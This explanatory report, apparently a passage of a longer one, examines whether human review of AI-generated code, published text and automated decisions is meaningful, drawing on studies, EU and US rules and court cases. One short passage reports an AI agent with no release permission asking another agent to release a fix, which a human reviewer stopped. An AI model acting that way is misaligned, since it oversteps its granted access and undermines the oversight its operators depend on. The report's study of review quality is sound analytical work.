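AI may not account for all of this growth. When He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and allowed for changes that affected the whole company each month, they estimated that AI use had multiplied output by about 1.5. They also checked whether developers had met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request had grown from 35 changed lines to 61.

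The number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to read. The pull requests were also longer.

| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| With human approval but no comment | about 50% | about 50% |
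| With an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

He and colleagues call a review substantive if it includes any comment written by a person. This test is looser than the one Yang and colleagues used, since a comment such as "nice work" would pass. The 21 percent is therefore better read as the share of pull requests that a person commented on than as the share that a person tested.

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. She seems to have had a fairly fixed amount of attention for detailed review, and to have approved most of the extra work without comment.

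### Whether the code got worse

Despite all this, the outcomes that He and colleagues could measure barely changed. They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, and reverts became a slightly smaller share of all pull requests. If AI-authored changes had often been faulty, developers might have been more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after one of theirs was merged, but they were not.

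On one reading, quality held up. The automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or the human reviews that disappeared may never have caught much. The share of pull requests with a written human comment fell, but the number of pull requests had tripled, so the total with a comment probably rose by more than half. AI-authored changes drew about 9 percent more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and spent about 20 percent longer in review. Reviewers at this company were evidently reading at least some of the AI's code with care.

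The measures may instead be too coarse to detect a decline. This is clearly true of the merge rate, because reviewers who stop checking code will approve almost all of it, whatever its quality. He and colleagues make much the same point, that a merge rate is weak evidence of quality once review has become lenient or automated. The rate also wasn't quite flat. The share of pull requests that were not merged rose from 9 to 15 percent, which could mean that people rejected more bad code or that developers abandoned more experiments.

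Reverts are better evidence, because they happen after the merge and depend less on how strict the review was. But a team won't revert a faulty change until it notices the fault. A team may take months to discover a security hole, and will rarely revert code just because it is hard to maintain. When an agent can write a repair in minutes, the team may also fix a faulty change instead of reverting it.

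He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The developers may have been clearing old bugs they had never had time for, or repairing new ones that AI had introduced. The researchers couldn't tell which without the company's list of reported bugs. Their two-week check would also have missed any repair by a colleague, or by the same developer a month later.

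The figures on review effort don't prove that the code got worse, but they make stable outcomes less reassuring. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold, as their share grew from 11 to 32 percent and the total number of pull requests tripled. He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly but that they can't rule out slower damage, which seems right. Going further would require tracing the company's outages and reported bugs back to the changes that caused them, then comparing the changes that people had reviewed with those they had not.

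Human comments have also become sparser in public projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined merged pull requests from 224 organizations that publish AI software. Excluding accounts that submit changes in bulk, people still reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without detected AI use, as they had in early 2024, and a slightly smaller share of those with it. But by June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46 percent of their early 2024 level for pull requests without detected AI use, and to 36 percent for those with it.

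Some of that fall could be due to longer changes. If a reviewer leaves two comments on each change and AI makes the changes twice as long, her comments per line will halve even though she writes just as much. The 42 bulk accounts had far less review. In the most recent data, people looked at fewer than 30 percent of these accounts' pull requests.

### How AI laboratories say they check their models' code

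The companies that build coding agents also use them heavily. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also says its engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. With that increase, an engineer who once spent an hour a day reading a colleague's code would need eight hours, a whole working day, to read all of it at the same speed.

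Fortune (2026) reports that Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said review became the new constraint once Claude had sped up the writing of code, and that the company responded with a team of Claude instances. *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, by Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, gives a more detailed account.

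When someone opens a pull request at Anthropic, several AI agents review it, each looking for a narrow class of problem. The company sorts its code by risk and reserves human review for "regulated or truly critical code". Some code bases require human approval for every change, while in others Claude can review and merge code itself. The system then logs each approval with its reasons, and people review a sample weighted toward riskier changes.

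Anthropic also tests its AI reviewers before relying on them. A new reviewer starts in "shadow mode", in which people must approve its comments, and the security team tries to get malicious changes past it. These changes are seeded errors, like the four in the simulated patient messages, but here they test the AI reviewer. Clinton doesn't mention a similar test of the human reviewers.

He does describe a case in which human review worked. Anthropic had an agent that investigated outages but had no permission to release fixes. After a model upgrade, it asked another Claude agent over the workplace chat to release one. The request reached a human review gate, where the reviewer stopped it. Anthropic then began limiting which other agents an agent can reach, instead of relying on the agent's instructions.

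Clinton gives two measures of how well the automated review performs. The share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16 to 54 percent, and the current system would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. Both results are encouraging, but the system would still have missed about two-thirds of those bugs. Clinton also doesn't define "substantive" or say how many of the comments were correct, although the agents must write a proof of each finding.

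The largest gap in his account is human review. He says engineers own "final approval", and also that Claude reviews and merges some code. He doesn't say what share of pull requests is merged without a person reading them, how long people spend on the ones they do read, or how often the people who check the sample disagree with the AI.

He doesn't give the size of the sample either, which determines what it can detect. Bodkin and colleagues calculated sample sizes for their own proposal, in which independent auditors would question staff about randomly chosen work to see whether they understood it. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 checks give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure, but if 5 percent would fail, 90 checks are needed. The same arithmetic applies to a sample of automated approvals, provided that the checks are random and the person checking recognizes every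 failure. Weighting the sample toward risky changes should help, but how much depends on how well the company can identify them.

OpenAI's practice is less clear from the sources that Bodkin and colleagues collected. One of its researchers, Daniel Selsam, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another, who posts under the name roon, wrote that staff have no real choice but to let one copy of Astra, the company's latest model, read another copy's output. These are personal remarks and may not describe the rules for important code, but they suggest that some people responsible for the code no longer read it.

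OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures on how often people intervene in an agent's work. The figures don't distinguish between an engineer who intervenes because she has read the code and found a flaw and one who intervenes only because the program crashed. According to Bodkin and colleagues, no leading laboratory has published a measure of whether its staff understand what their agents produce.

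Google Cloud describes a "review gridlock" in which one enormous pull request splits into many smaller ones. Its remedies include automatic style checks and mandatory AI-generated tests. A test can expose a mistake that a tired reader would miss, because it runs the code. But if the same model writes both the code and the test, both may be based on the same wrong interpretation of the task, and the code may pass anyway. Google Cloud also says that the ratio of bugs to code stays constant as development speeds up. If that is right, a team that writes twice as much code will produce twice as many bugs.

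### Testers who accepted drafted reports

AI has also begun to draft reports about faults in other AI systems. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 people to test shopping chatbots by trying to make them give harmful or misleading answers. Each person worked both with and without help from AI agents. One agent suggested things to try, another flagged possible failures in the chatbot's answers, and a third drafted the report. The tester decided what counted as a failure and what to submit.

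With this help, the average share of testers' attacks that succeeded rose from 4.0 to 14.2 percent, and each tester tried a wider range of attacks. But Park and colleagues found that testers frequently accepted the flagged failures and drafted reports with little modification. The workflow left these decisions to people because whether an answer is harmful can depend on who asked and what they will do with it.

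An unedited report may still be correct, as the housing association's sentence would have been if the survey had supported its figure. Park and colleagues don't say in their summary of results how many of the accepted reports were correct. Readers can't infer this from the higher success rate, which measures how often an attack worked rather than how accurately the report described it.

The agents' dependence on each other is a reason for caution. If the second agent wrongly flagged a phone's battery life as invented, the third could turn that mistake into a fluent report. A tester who accepted both the flag and the report would have put her name to the finding without judging it herself. She could have checked the battery life in the phone's specifications.

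Park and colleagues also interviewed four people who act on such reports at work. The interviewees wanted to know how each finding was made, what the testers had and hadn't covered, and whether a successful attack would still work after a repair. If a report includes the exact messages sent to the chatbot, they can repeat the attack even if the tester who submitted the report hadn't read the draft.

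## Laws and court cases that ask whether a person really reviewed

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required organizations to label AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They may omit the label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

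The Act doesn't require anyone to review a draft. A publisher can post AI text unread as long as it adds the label, which discloses the text's origin but doesn't indicate whether it is accurate. But a publisher that omits the label is in effect claiming that someone reviewed the text, so regulators need a way to tell a review from a quick edit of the wording.

### Whether proofreading counts as review

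In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) defines human review as "the deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgment. The review must at least include fact-checking. Editorial control belongs to someone, such as an editor-in-chief, who can approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds and who uses that power in practice.

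Under the guidelines, spell-checking, grammatical correction, automated review and cursory approval do not qualify, and merely having an editorial policy isn't enough either. In one of the Commission's examples, articles written by AI need a label when an AI system reviews and edits them and a human editor then makes a superficial grammar check.

Of the four ways to handle the housing association's sentence about urgent repairs, only looking up the survey would meet this standard. But the guidelines don't specify how many claims a reviewer must check. An editor who verified one figure out of thirty could argue she had done some fact-checking, and a regulator would have to decide whether that was enough. The guidelines are not binding, though the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) expects national authorities to use them as their primary reference.

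The rule covers only part of the work that people sign off, because the text must be published and must concern something that merits public debate or scrutiny. Text counts as published when a fairly large number of unrelated readers can access it, which excludes a doctor's message to a patient, a company's internal memo and a consultant's advice to a client. The Commission's examples of text the rule covers include a storm warning from a meteorological institute, an AI summary of a news article about a town council's decision, and a listed company's report to investors. The rule doesn't cover fantasy novels or most advertising.

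The guidelines also cover AI edits made after sign-off, which may be how the false references got into Deloitte's report for the Australian government. Any substantive AI change after the review cancels the exemption. If a colleague has a chatbot shorten the housing report after the fact-checker approved it, and the chatbot changes what a sentence claims, the association has to label the page or have someone review it again. The guidelines are less clear about changes that affect only style, because one sentence covers any AI reformulation after sign-off, while the next refers only to substantive changes. A cautious publisher would have a person check the new version either way.

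### The records a publisher must keep

A voluntary code of practice describes how publishers can show that they comply. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission (2026) published the final version on June 10, 2026. Broadcasters, newspapers and other media providers that already follow editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories need a policy for human review or editorial control. The final code requires fewer records than the first draft, the European Commission's *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025).

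| Record | First draft, December 2025 | Final code, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility | Required | Required |
| Overview of the measures and staff assigned to review | Required | Required |
| Date of the review and approval | Required | Not required |
| Reference to the approved version, such as a file name | Required | Not required |
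| Nature of the review | Optional | Optional |

The final code explicitly exempts signatories from documenting individual reviews. This spares a small organization from filling in a form for every web page, and a date and a file name wouldn't have proved that anyone checked a fact. The code is also meant to protect editorial independence and journalists' sources.

Those two records would still have been useful. A reference to the approved version would let an authority compare that version with the published page and see whether the text had changed after sign-off. Without it, an authority may find it hard to apply the Commission's rule about later AI edits. A publisher could also meet the code's record-keeping requirements with a good policy that its staff ignore. Under the guidelines, that would not count as review, so a publisher that expects to have to prove its case should keep more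 records than the code requires.

On July 8, 2026, the Commission judged the code adequate but added that adhering to it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content* (2026). By mid-November, the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories. Of these, 219 had signed the section on labeling, including Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and the European Court of Auditors. Organizations that don't sign must show compliance another way, and according to the guidelines, authorities may ask them for more information.

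The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives December 2, 2026 as the end of a transitional period for AI systems already on the market in August. After that date, the labeling duty and the exemption for reviewed text apply regardless of which system produced the draft. The AI Act allows fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

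### Decisions about people

An older European law deals with decisions instead of published text. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refusal of credit is a typical example. The right has exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent, but even then they can usually ask for a human to intervene.

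Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives companies a reason to put an employee at the end of an automated process. If one click by that employee made the decision human, the article would protect almost nobody. In guidelines revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities said that a company can't avoid the rule by fabricating human involvement. Oversight has to be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture", and the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision. That person should also consider all the relevant data. The authorities told companies to record how far people are involved and at what stage when they assess a system's risks.

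In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, which calculated scores that banks used to decide on loans. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. Article 22 can therefore apply to a company that supplies scores even when a person at another company makes the final decision.

### What Uber could not show about its reviewers

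The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the test to ride-hailing companies on April 4, 2023. Several drivers had lost access to Uber's app after its systems detected signs of fraud. Uber replied that specialists in its risk team had investigated, and that two employees had to agree before it deactivated an account. A lower court had accepted this explanation in 2021.

The appeal court concluded that the human involvement was little more than a symbolic act. Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before deciding. Uber said it was disappointed and maintained that its process included meaningful human review.

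A second approval adds no check if the first employee trusts the software and the second trusts the first, because neither has examined the evidence. Uber lost because it failed to show what its employees had contributed. The judgment doesn't prove that they contributed nothing, or that they approved decisions in this way.

The same court ruled on Ola, another ride-hailing company, that day. In 2021 the lower court had found that Ola deducted money from drivers' earnings through a fully automated process. The appeal court ordered Ola to explain more of its automated decision-making, including its use of fraud probability scores and earnings profiles. The Uber ruling is more useful for judging a sign-off because the Ola case involved less argument about what reviewers did.

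### California's definition of human involvement

California's privacy regulations, which took effect in January 2026, include a similar test. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in important matters such as jobs, housing, lending and health care. Businesses that already use such technology have until January 1, 2027 to comply with these rules, which require them to tell people about it and, in many cases, let them opt out.

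A business falls outside these rules if a human is genuinely involved in the decision. The regulations require that person to do or have the following:

- know how to interpret and use the technology's output
- review and analyze the output, along with any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

European regulators have much the same requirements. In both places, the reviewer must be competent, have access to the evidence and have the power to change the result. The Commission's guidelines on published text include close equivalents of these requirements.

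A reviewer can have all of these and still not review anything. Suppose a landlord's software recommends rejecting an applicant. The letting agent understands the score, can open the applicant's file and may overrule the software, but she clicks "reject" without opening the file. She doesn't meet California's definition, because it requires her to analyze the information as well as have access to it.

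### Cigna's doctors and 1.2 seconds a claim

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system used by Cigna, a large American health insurer. The software compared the procedure on a patient's bill with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. If the two didn't match, it marked the claim for denial and sent it to one of Cigna's doctors, who could sign off on a whole batch at once.

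Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said that the doctors didn't open the patients' files and that it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials. Cigna expected only about 5 percent of patients to appeal, according to the report.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple tool for checking billing codes, not AI, and that it sped up payment for common, low-cost procedures. It also said the review didn't deny anyone care because it took place after treatment, and that doctors could resubmit a claim with a corrected code.

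This reply is partly reasonable, since a doctor adds little to a comparison of two codes and software may do it more reliably. But a denial can still leave the patient paying for the test. And if the comparison needed no medical judgment, it's hard to see why Cigna put doctors' names on the denials. A patient who gets a letter signed by a doctor is likely to assume that the doctor looked at her case.

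Patients brought a proposed class action against Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. They argue that their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and that Cigna broke this promise by using an algorithm followed by a batch sign-off. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to continue. At that stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did.

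### State laws on insurance denials

Several states have since passed laws on who may refuse a claim. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect on July 1, 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial individually before the insurer refuses a claim or prior authorization request on grounds of medical necessity. The director must use independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source.

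The requirement of individual review appears to rule out signing 50 denials with one click. The part about other sources covers software, a nurse's summary and an outside contractor, so an insurer can't avoid it by arguing, as Cigna did about PxDx, that its tool isn't AI.

The word "solely" could weaken the law, as it could have weakened the GDPR. A medical director might read the software's recommendation, glance at the patient's record for a few seconds and agree. She has used a second source, but it would be hard to establish whether she exercised independent judgment. The law doesn't set a minimum time for each case. That is probably sensible, since an obvious case may need only a minute and a director could leave a file open without reading it.

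Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, a licensed physician or another qualified professional must decide on medical necessity and must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. In 2025, Texas prohibited the use of automated systems to make denials based on medical necessity, even in part. Insurers there can still use software for administrative work, so the person who makes the decision may be working from a file that software prepared.

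### Lawyers who signed without opening the cases

Under Rule 11 of the U.S. Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in law and that its factual claims have, or are likely to have, supporting evidence. The lawyer certifies this to the best of their knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", so the signature also certifies that they looked into the matter. It doesn't guarantee that every statement is correct. By contrast, someone who signs an electronic record under the Food and Drug Administration's rule may only be recording approval or authorship.

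In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a case in federal court in Alabama, nobody on the defense team made that inquiry. Frankie Johnson, a prisoner who had been stabbed, sued prison officials for failing to protect him. The law firm Butler Snow defended Jefferson Dunn, the former head of the state's prison system. In May 2025 Johnson's lawyers told the court that two of the firm's motions cited cases that appeared not to exist, and Judge Anna Manasco confirmed that the citations were false.

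Matthew Reeves, a partner at the firm, asked ChatGPT for cases while revising the motions, to support points of law he thought were well established. He added the results without looking them up. William Cranford signed and filed the motions without checking the additions. William Lunsford, who led the team and whose name was also on the motions, didn't check them either.

So the false citations entered the drafts during human review. Reeves, the experienced colleague, was supposed to improve the drafts, and Cranford apparently saw no reason to check a partner's work. Each lawyer could assume that another had read the cases. Anyone who searched for them in a legal database would have found the problem within minutes.

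In July 2025 Manasco publicly reprimanded all three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the Alabama State Bar. She also ordered them to give copies of her decision to their clients, and to the opposing lawyers and judges in their other cases. She considered a fine inadequate because earlier fines had not stopped lawyers from filing invented citations. She did not sanction the firm, which had warned its lawyers about AI and restricted its use, and which hired another law firm after the discovery to check citations in its other cases.

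Manasco based these sanctions on the court's inherent power to punish misconduct rather than on Rule 11, which exempts motions about discovery, the stage at which the parties exchange evidence. Using that power requires bad faith or something close to it, a standard that is hard to meet when people hadn't intended to deceive anyone. She reasoned that lawyers had received so many warnings about invented citations by 2025 that filing them unchecked went well beyond ordinary carelessness.

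A senior lawyer can't reread every case that a colleague cites, and what counts as a reasonable inquiry depends on the circumstances. But the team could have divided the work, with one lawyer opening each case and reporting back to the others, so that Lunsford could rely on a check that someone had made.

### Names, procedures and evidence of thought

These rules differ in what they demand of an organization before anything goes wrong.

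| Rule | Named person | Process | What the reviewer has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(4), with its guidelines and code | Yes, whoever holds editorial responsibility | Yes, a policy for review before publication | Examine the substance and check facts |
| GDPR, Article 22, with regulators' guidelines | No, but someone with authority and competence | Yes, an assessment of how people are involved | Consider all the relevant data |
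| California's privacy regulations | No, but someone who can interpret the output and change the decision | The definition doesn't prescribe one | Analyze the output and other relevant information |
| Arizona's HB 2175 | A medical director | Yes, individual review before each denial | Exercise independent medical judgment |
| Federal Rule 11 | Yes, the lawyer who signs | No fixed procedure | Make a reasonable inquiry |

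A requirement to name the reviewer is the easiest to verify, but a name is the weakest evidence of review. Cranford's name was on the motions, for example, and doctors' names were on Cigna's denials. A name is still useful afterward because a court or regulator knows whom to question. Manasco could ask each lawyer what he had done, whereas Uber hadn't identified the employees on its team or explained their qualifications.

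Every rule in the table also requires some form of thought, but none provides a way to observe it directly. That hardly mattered in *Johnson v. Dunn*, because the other side could check whether the cited cases existed and had good reason to do so. An insurance denial is much harder to assess from outside, because the patient receives the same letter whether or not the medical director opened the file.

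## How to tell from workflow records whether review was real

A patient who receives a denial letter can't see whether the medical director opened the file, but the insurer often can, because its software records who opened what. Many workplaces keep similar records, even though they never planned to measure review. A document system stores versions and times, a code-hosting website stores comments, and a hospital's record system stores which pages a doctor viewed.

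Workflow logs record a reviewer's actions, and anyone inspecting them has to infer whether she checked the draft. An action is evidence of a check if it is more likely when the reviewer checked the draft than when she didn't. Nearly every review ends with a click on "approve", whether it was careful or careless, so the click is weak evidence. A reviewer is much more likely to correct a drug dose if she has checked the draft, so a corrected dose is better evidence.

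### Nine signals and how people can fake them

| Signal | What it shows | What it misses | How someone could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval stamp | Who released the draft, and when | Whether that person read it | Click the button, or lend a colleague the login |
| Time open | A very short time rules out a full reading | What the reviewer did during a long one | Leave the window open |
| Edit distance | How much of the wording changed | Whether the changes mattered, and any check that led to no change | Rewrite the greeting |
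| Type of edit | Whether figures, names or degrees of certainty changed | Errors the reviewer left in | Change a correct detail to another acceptable one |
| Sources opened | The reviewer had the evidence on screen | Whether she compared it with the draft, and what she already knew | Open each link and close it |
| Questions raised | What the reviewer doubted, in words that others can assess | Checks that raised no doubt | Paste in stock questions |
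| Rejection rate | The reviewer sometimes holds drafts back | Whether the rejections were right | Reject a few sound drafts |
| Errors found after release | Some errors got past the reviewer | Errors that nobody has noticed | Correct mistakes quietly |
| Seeded errors caught | How many known mistakes the reviewer catches | Errors unlike the planted ones | Learn to recognize planted errors, or warn colleagues |

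An approval is more useful if the log shows which version of the draft it covers. Describing a 2024 study of five large software projects, Vivian Voss reports that reviewers approved 64.7 percent of pull requests without a comment. More late changes followed these silent approvals than followed reviews with comments, so the reviewer had never seen some of the released code. An inspector can find such cases by comparing the approved version with the released one.

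Errors found after release are strong evidence that a particular draft had a problem, but the number found depends on who checks. The false references in Deloitte's report were discovered because an academic looked them up. If nobody reads a reviewer's reports, no errors will be recorded against that reviewer. A reviewer who handles the hardest drafts, or the most drafts, will collect more errors than an equally careful colleague.

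### Seventy seconds for 1,200 words

Reading speed limits how quickly a reviewer can read a whole draft. In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that people silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most adults fall between 175 and 300. At 240 words a minute, a 1,200-word draft takes five minutes to read.

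| Kind of reading | Words per minute | Time for 1,200 words |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an out-of-place word in difficult paragraphs | 130 to 154 | About 8 to 9 minutes |
| Average for non-fiction | 238 | 5 minutes |
| Upper end of the usual adult range | 300 | 4 minutes |
| Skimming for ideas | 450 | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| Fastest confirmed in a laboratory with comprehension | 800 | 1 minute 30 seconds |
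| Approval after 70 seconds | 1,029 | 1 minute 10 seconds |

The 800-words-a-minute figure comes from Education Progress. Readers reached that speed only when the words appeared one after another in the same spot, so their eyes didn't have to move. Earlier research that Brysbaert cites found that nobody can exceed 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding. A reviewer who opened the draft for the first time and approved it 70 seconds later therefore didn't read all of it properly.

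The top row is closest to a reviewer's job. It comes from a test in which students had to tick a word that spoiled the sense of each paragraph, and they took nearly twice as long as an average reader would. Even five minutes is therefore a low estimate for someone looking for mistakes, and it leaves no time to open a source.

The test can miss real review. The reviewer may have read a printed copy, an email preview or an earlier version that differed by one line, so an inspector should add up every visit before drawing a conclusion. A short visit may also have included a real check of one claim. The housing employee who already had the tenant survey open could have corrected the figure for urgent repairs in 70 seconds, though she couldn't honestly have signed off on the other 1,150 words without reading them.

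The time a document was open can show that the reviewer didn't read it, but not that they did. Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per denial was too short for anyone to have read a patient's file. An average of 12 minutes wouldn't have shown that anyone had, because a reviewer can leave a file open while on the phone.

Review time can still serve as a warning sign for a whole team. Meta (2022) wanted its programmers to review one another's code faster but worried that this would encourage rubber-stamping, so it also tracked "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spent looking at a change. If Eyeball Time had fallen along with waiting times, the company would have had reason to suspect that people were approving code unread. Smaller changes or a clearer display could also reduce Eyeball Time, so a drop calls for a closer look at the reviews themselves.

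Faster review isn't necessarily worse. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave people checking AI agents' work a new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors sooner and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully change. A manager who judged the display by speed or confidence would have thought it improved the checking.

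Doctors who perform colonoscopies have a longer history of measuring inspection time, which is how long they look for growths while withdrawing the instrument. *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition* describes an analysis in which each extra minute was associated with a 3.6 percent increase in the detection of adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. But time is only a moderate guide to the result of a single examination. In *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection*, it scored 0.701 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means that a randomly chosen examination that found an adenoma would be longer than a randomly chosen one that didn't about 70 percent of the time.

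NEJM Clinician asks whether longer colonoscopy inspections find more, or are only a mark of doctors who look more thoroughly. The answer matters to any office considering a minimum viewing time. If thorough people tend to take longer anyway, forcing a careless reviewer to keep a document open for five minutes will achieve little. *Targeting Withdrawal Time to 6 Minutes can Increase Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Hsieh, Tseng and Chou, 2009) supports setting a target, but it covers only one endoscopist, which isn't enough to settle the matter. Unlike a doctor withdrawing an instrument, a reviewer can also stop working during the extra minutes.

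### What a text comparison counts

A program can measure edits by comparing the AI draft with the released version. Guo and colleagues used a standard method, the Myers diff, on the visit notes at Irvine. It splits both versions into words and finds the shortest series of insertions and deletions that turns the draft into the released version. A deletion and an insertion at the same place count as a replacement. In 314 pairs of note sections, Guo and colleagues counted 556 insertions, 393 deletions and 855 replacements.

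Edit distance is the total of these changes. Suppose an employee revises two sentences in a letter to tenants:

| Part of the letter | AI draft | Released version | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | "Hello all, here is your update." | "Dear tenants, we are delighted to share our news." | 9 |
| Claim | "The new boiler may cut heating bills." | "The new boiler will cut heating bills." | 1 |

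The new greeting scores nine, for six replaced words and three inserted ones, though it doesn't commit the association to anything. Changing "may" to "will" scores only one, but it turns a possibility into a promise. Deleting "not" from a sentence would also score one. Moving a 100-word paragraph to another page could score 200, because the program may count each word as both a deletion and an insertion, even though the letter's claims stay the same.

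The score also depends on the tool. Some programs count a run of neighboring changes as a single edit, which would give the greeting one point instead of nine. Two departments can't compare their edit distances unless they use the same settings.

Sorting edits by type is more informative than counting them. A program can pick out changes to numbers, names, dates, units, negations and words that show how certain a claim is, such as "may" and "likely". A person can then read those few changes in context. An inspector should also separate hedges from courtesies, which the coders at Irvine grouped together.

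The direction of a change matters too. *Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) proposes a system for drafting scientific papers in which a revision fails if it removes a label of uncertainty without approval or turns an assumption into a fact. A similar rule would have stopped the boiler sentence and let the greeting through. But even an edit of the most serious type can introduce an error, such as changing a correct figure of 14 percent to 41.

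An employee who wants a high edit score could also ask a second chatbot to rewrite the draft, and the finished text may not show it. In one test in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), a classifier correctly identified 89 percent of AI-generated texts but only 63 percent of AI-edited ones, and it labeled 32 percent of the AI-edited texts as human. It also labeled 19 percent of the human texts as AI-edited, so a manager who relied on it to accuse staff of padding their edits would often accuse the wrong people.

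### Opened sources, questions and rejected drafts

Opening a source is better evidence of checking than editing is, because many errors can't be found any other way. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI reviewer checked drafts with three financial figures for each of three companies. Some drafts contained one wrong figure, such as a number from an earlier period or from another company. Such a figure can look as plausible as the right one, so a reviewer who doesn't already know the correct number has to look it up in the company's filing.

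A log with few lookups may also reflect a sensible decision. The experiment counted each lookup as three minutes of work and each missed error as ten hours. Checking all nine figures in a draft takes 27 minutes, so it saves time on average only if more than 4.5 percent of drafts contain an error (27 minutes divided by 600 minutes). If a missed error means 100 hours of work instead, the threshold falls to 0.45 percent. An inspector therefore has to know how much work a missed error would cause before concluding that a reviewer did too few lookups.

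Most logs record only that someone opened a file. Jha and colleagues propose a record for every claim in a document, with the exact wording, the page or file that supports it, the approver, the time, later changes and a flag for unresolved doubts. For the housing report, an entry might link "14 percent of our tenants" to a particular table in the survey. A reviewer could fill in that field without opening the survey, but a colleague could catch this by checking the table. In a small benchmark, Jha and colleagues found that their rules stopped language models from inventing citations, but they didn't test whether human approvers opened the evidence.

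A reviewer's questions can also be evidence of checking if they are specific. "Table 6 gives 14 percent for urgent repairs, so where does 38 come from?" is hard to write without looking at table 6, whereas "Are we happy with these numbers?" would fit any report. A count of comments would treat both questions the same and would include the comments with little substance that are common on changes to coding agents' instructions. An inspector should read a sample of the questions and check what happened to the draft afterward.

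A reviewer who has never rejected anything deserves a closer look, but not immediate blame. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has advised organizations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). Routine agreement alone isn't enough to flag someone, because agreeing with a good system is usually correct. The CT scan study also found the same agreement rate among radiologists who rarely hovered over the AI's alerts and those who did so most.

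An average can also hide careless decisions within a single process. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes recruitment in which a manager weighs up the scores, profiles and responses of successful candidates but rejects low-scoring ones with a click. The manager would appear to spend a fair amount of time on applications overall, but splitting the log by outcome would show that most of it went to the successful candidates.

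It also helps to look at when each decision was made. If overloaded reviewers decide in batches, as *Flow-by-Flow* warns, the monthly total may look normal while the log shows forty approvals a few seconds apart at the end of each Friday. Such a burst can be harmless, since some people read all day and record their decisions later. In that case, the records should show that they opened the documents earlier in the day.

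### Three reviewers and ten defective drafts

Suppose three reviewers each receive the same 100 drafts, 10 of which contain a serious factual error. Reviewer A approves every draft unchanged. Reviewer B rewrites the tone of 60 drafts without opening a source and catches no errors. Reviewer C checks the sources for every draft, corrects 8 of the 10 errors and edits nothing else.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
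|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts edited | 0 | 60 | 8 |
| Drafts with sources opened | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Defective drafts released | 10 | 10 | 2 |

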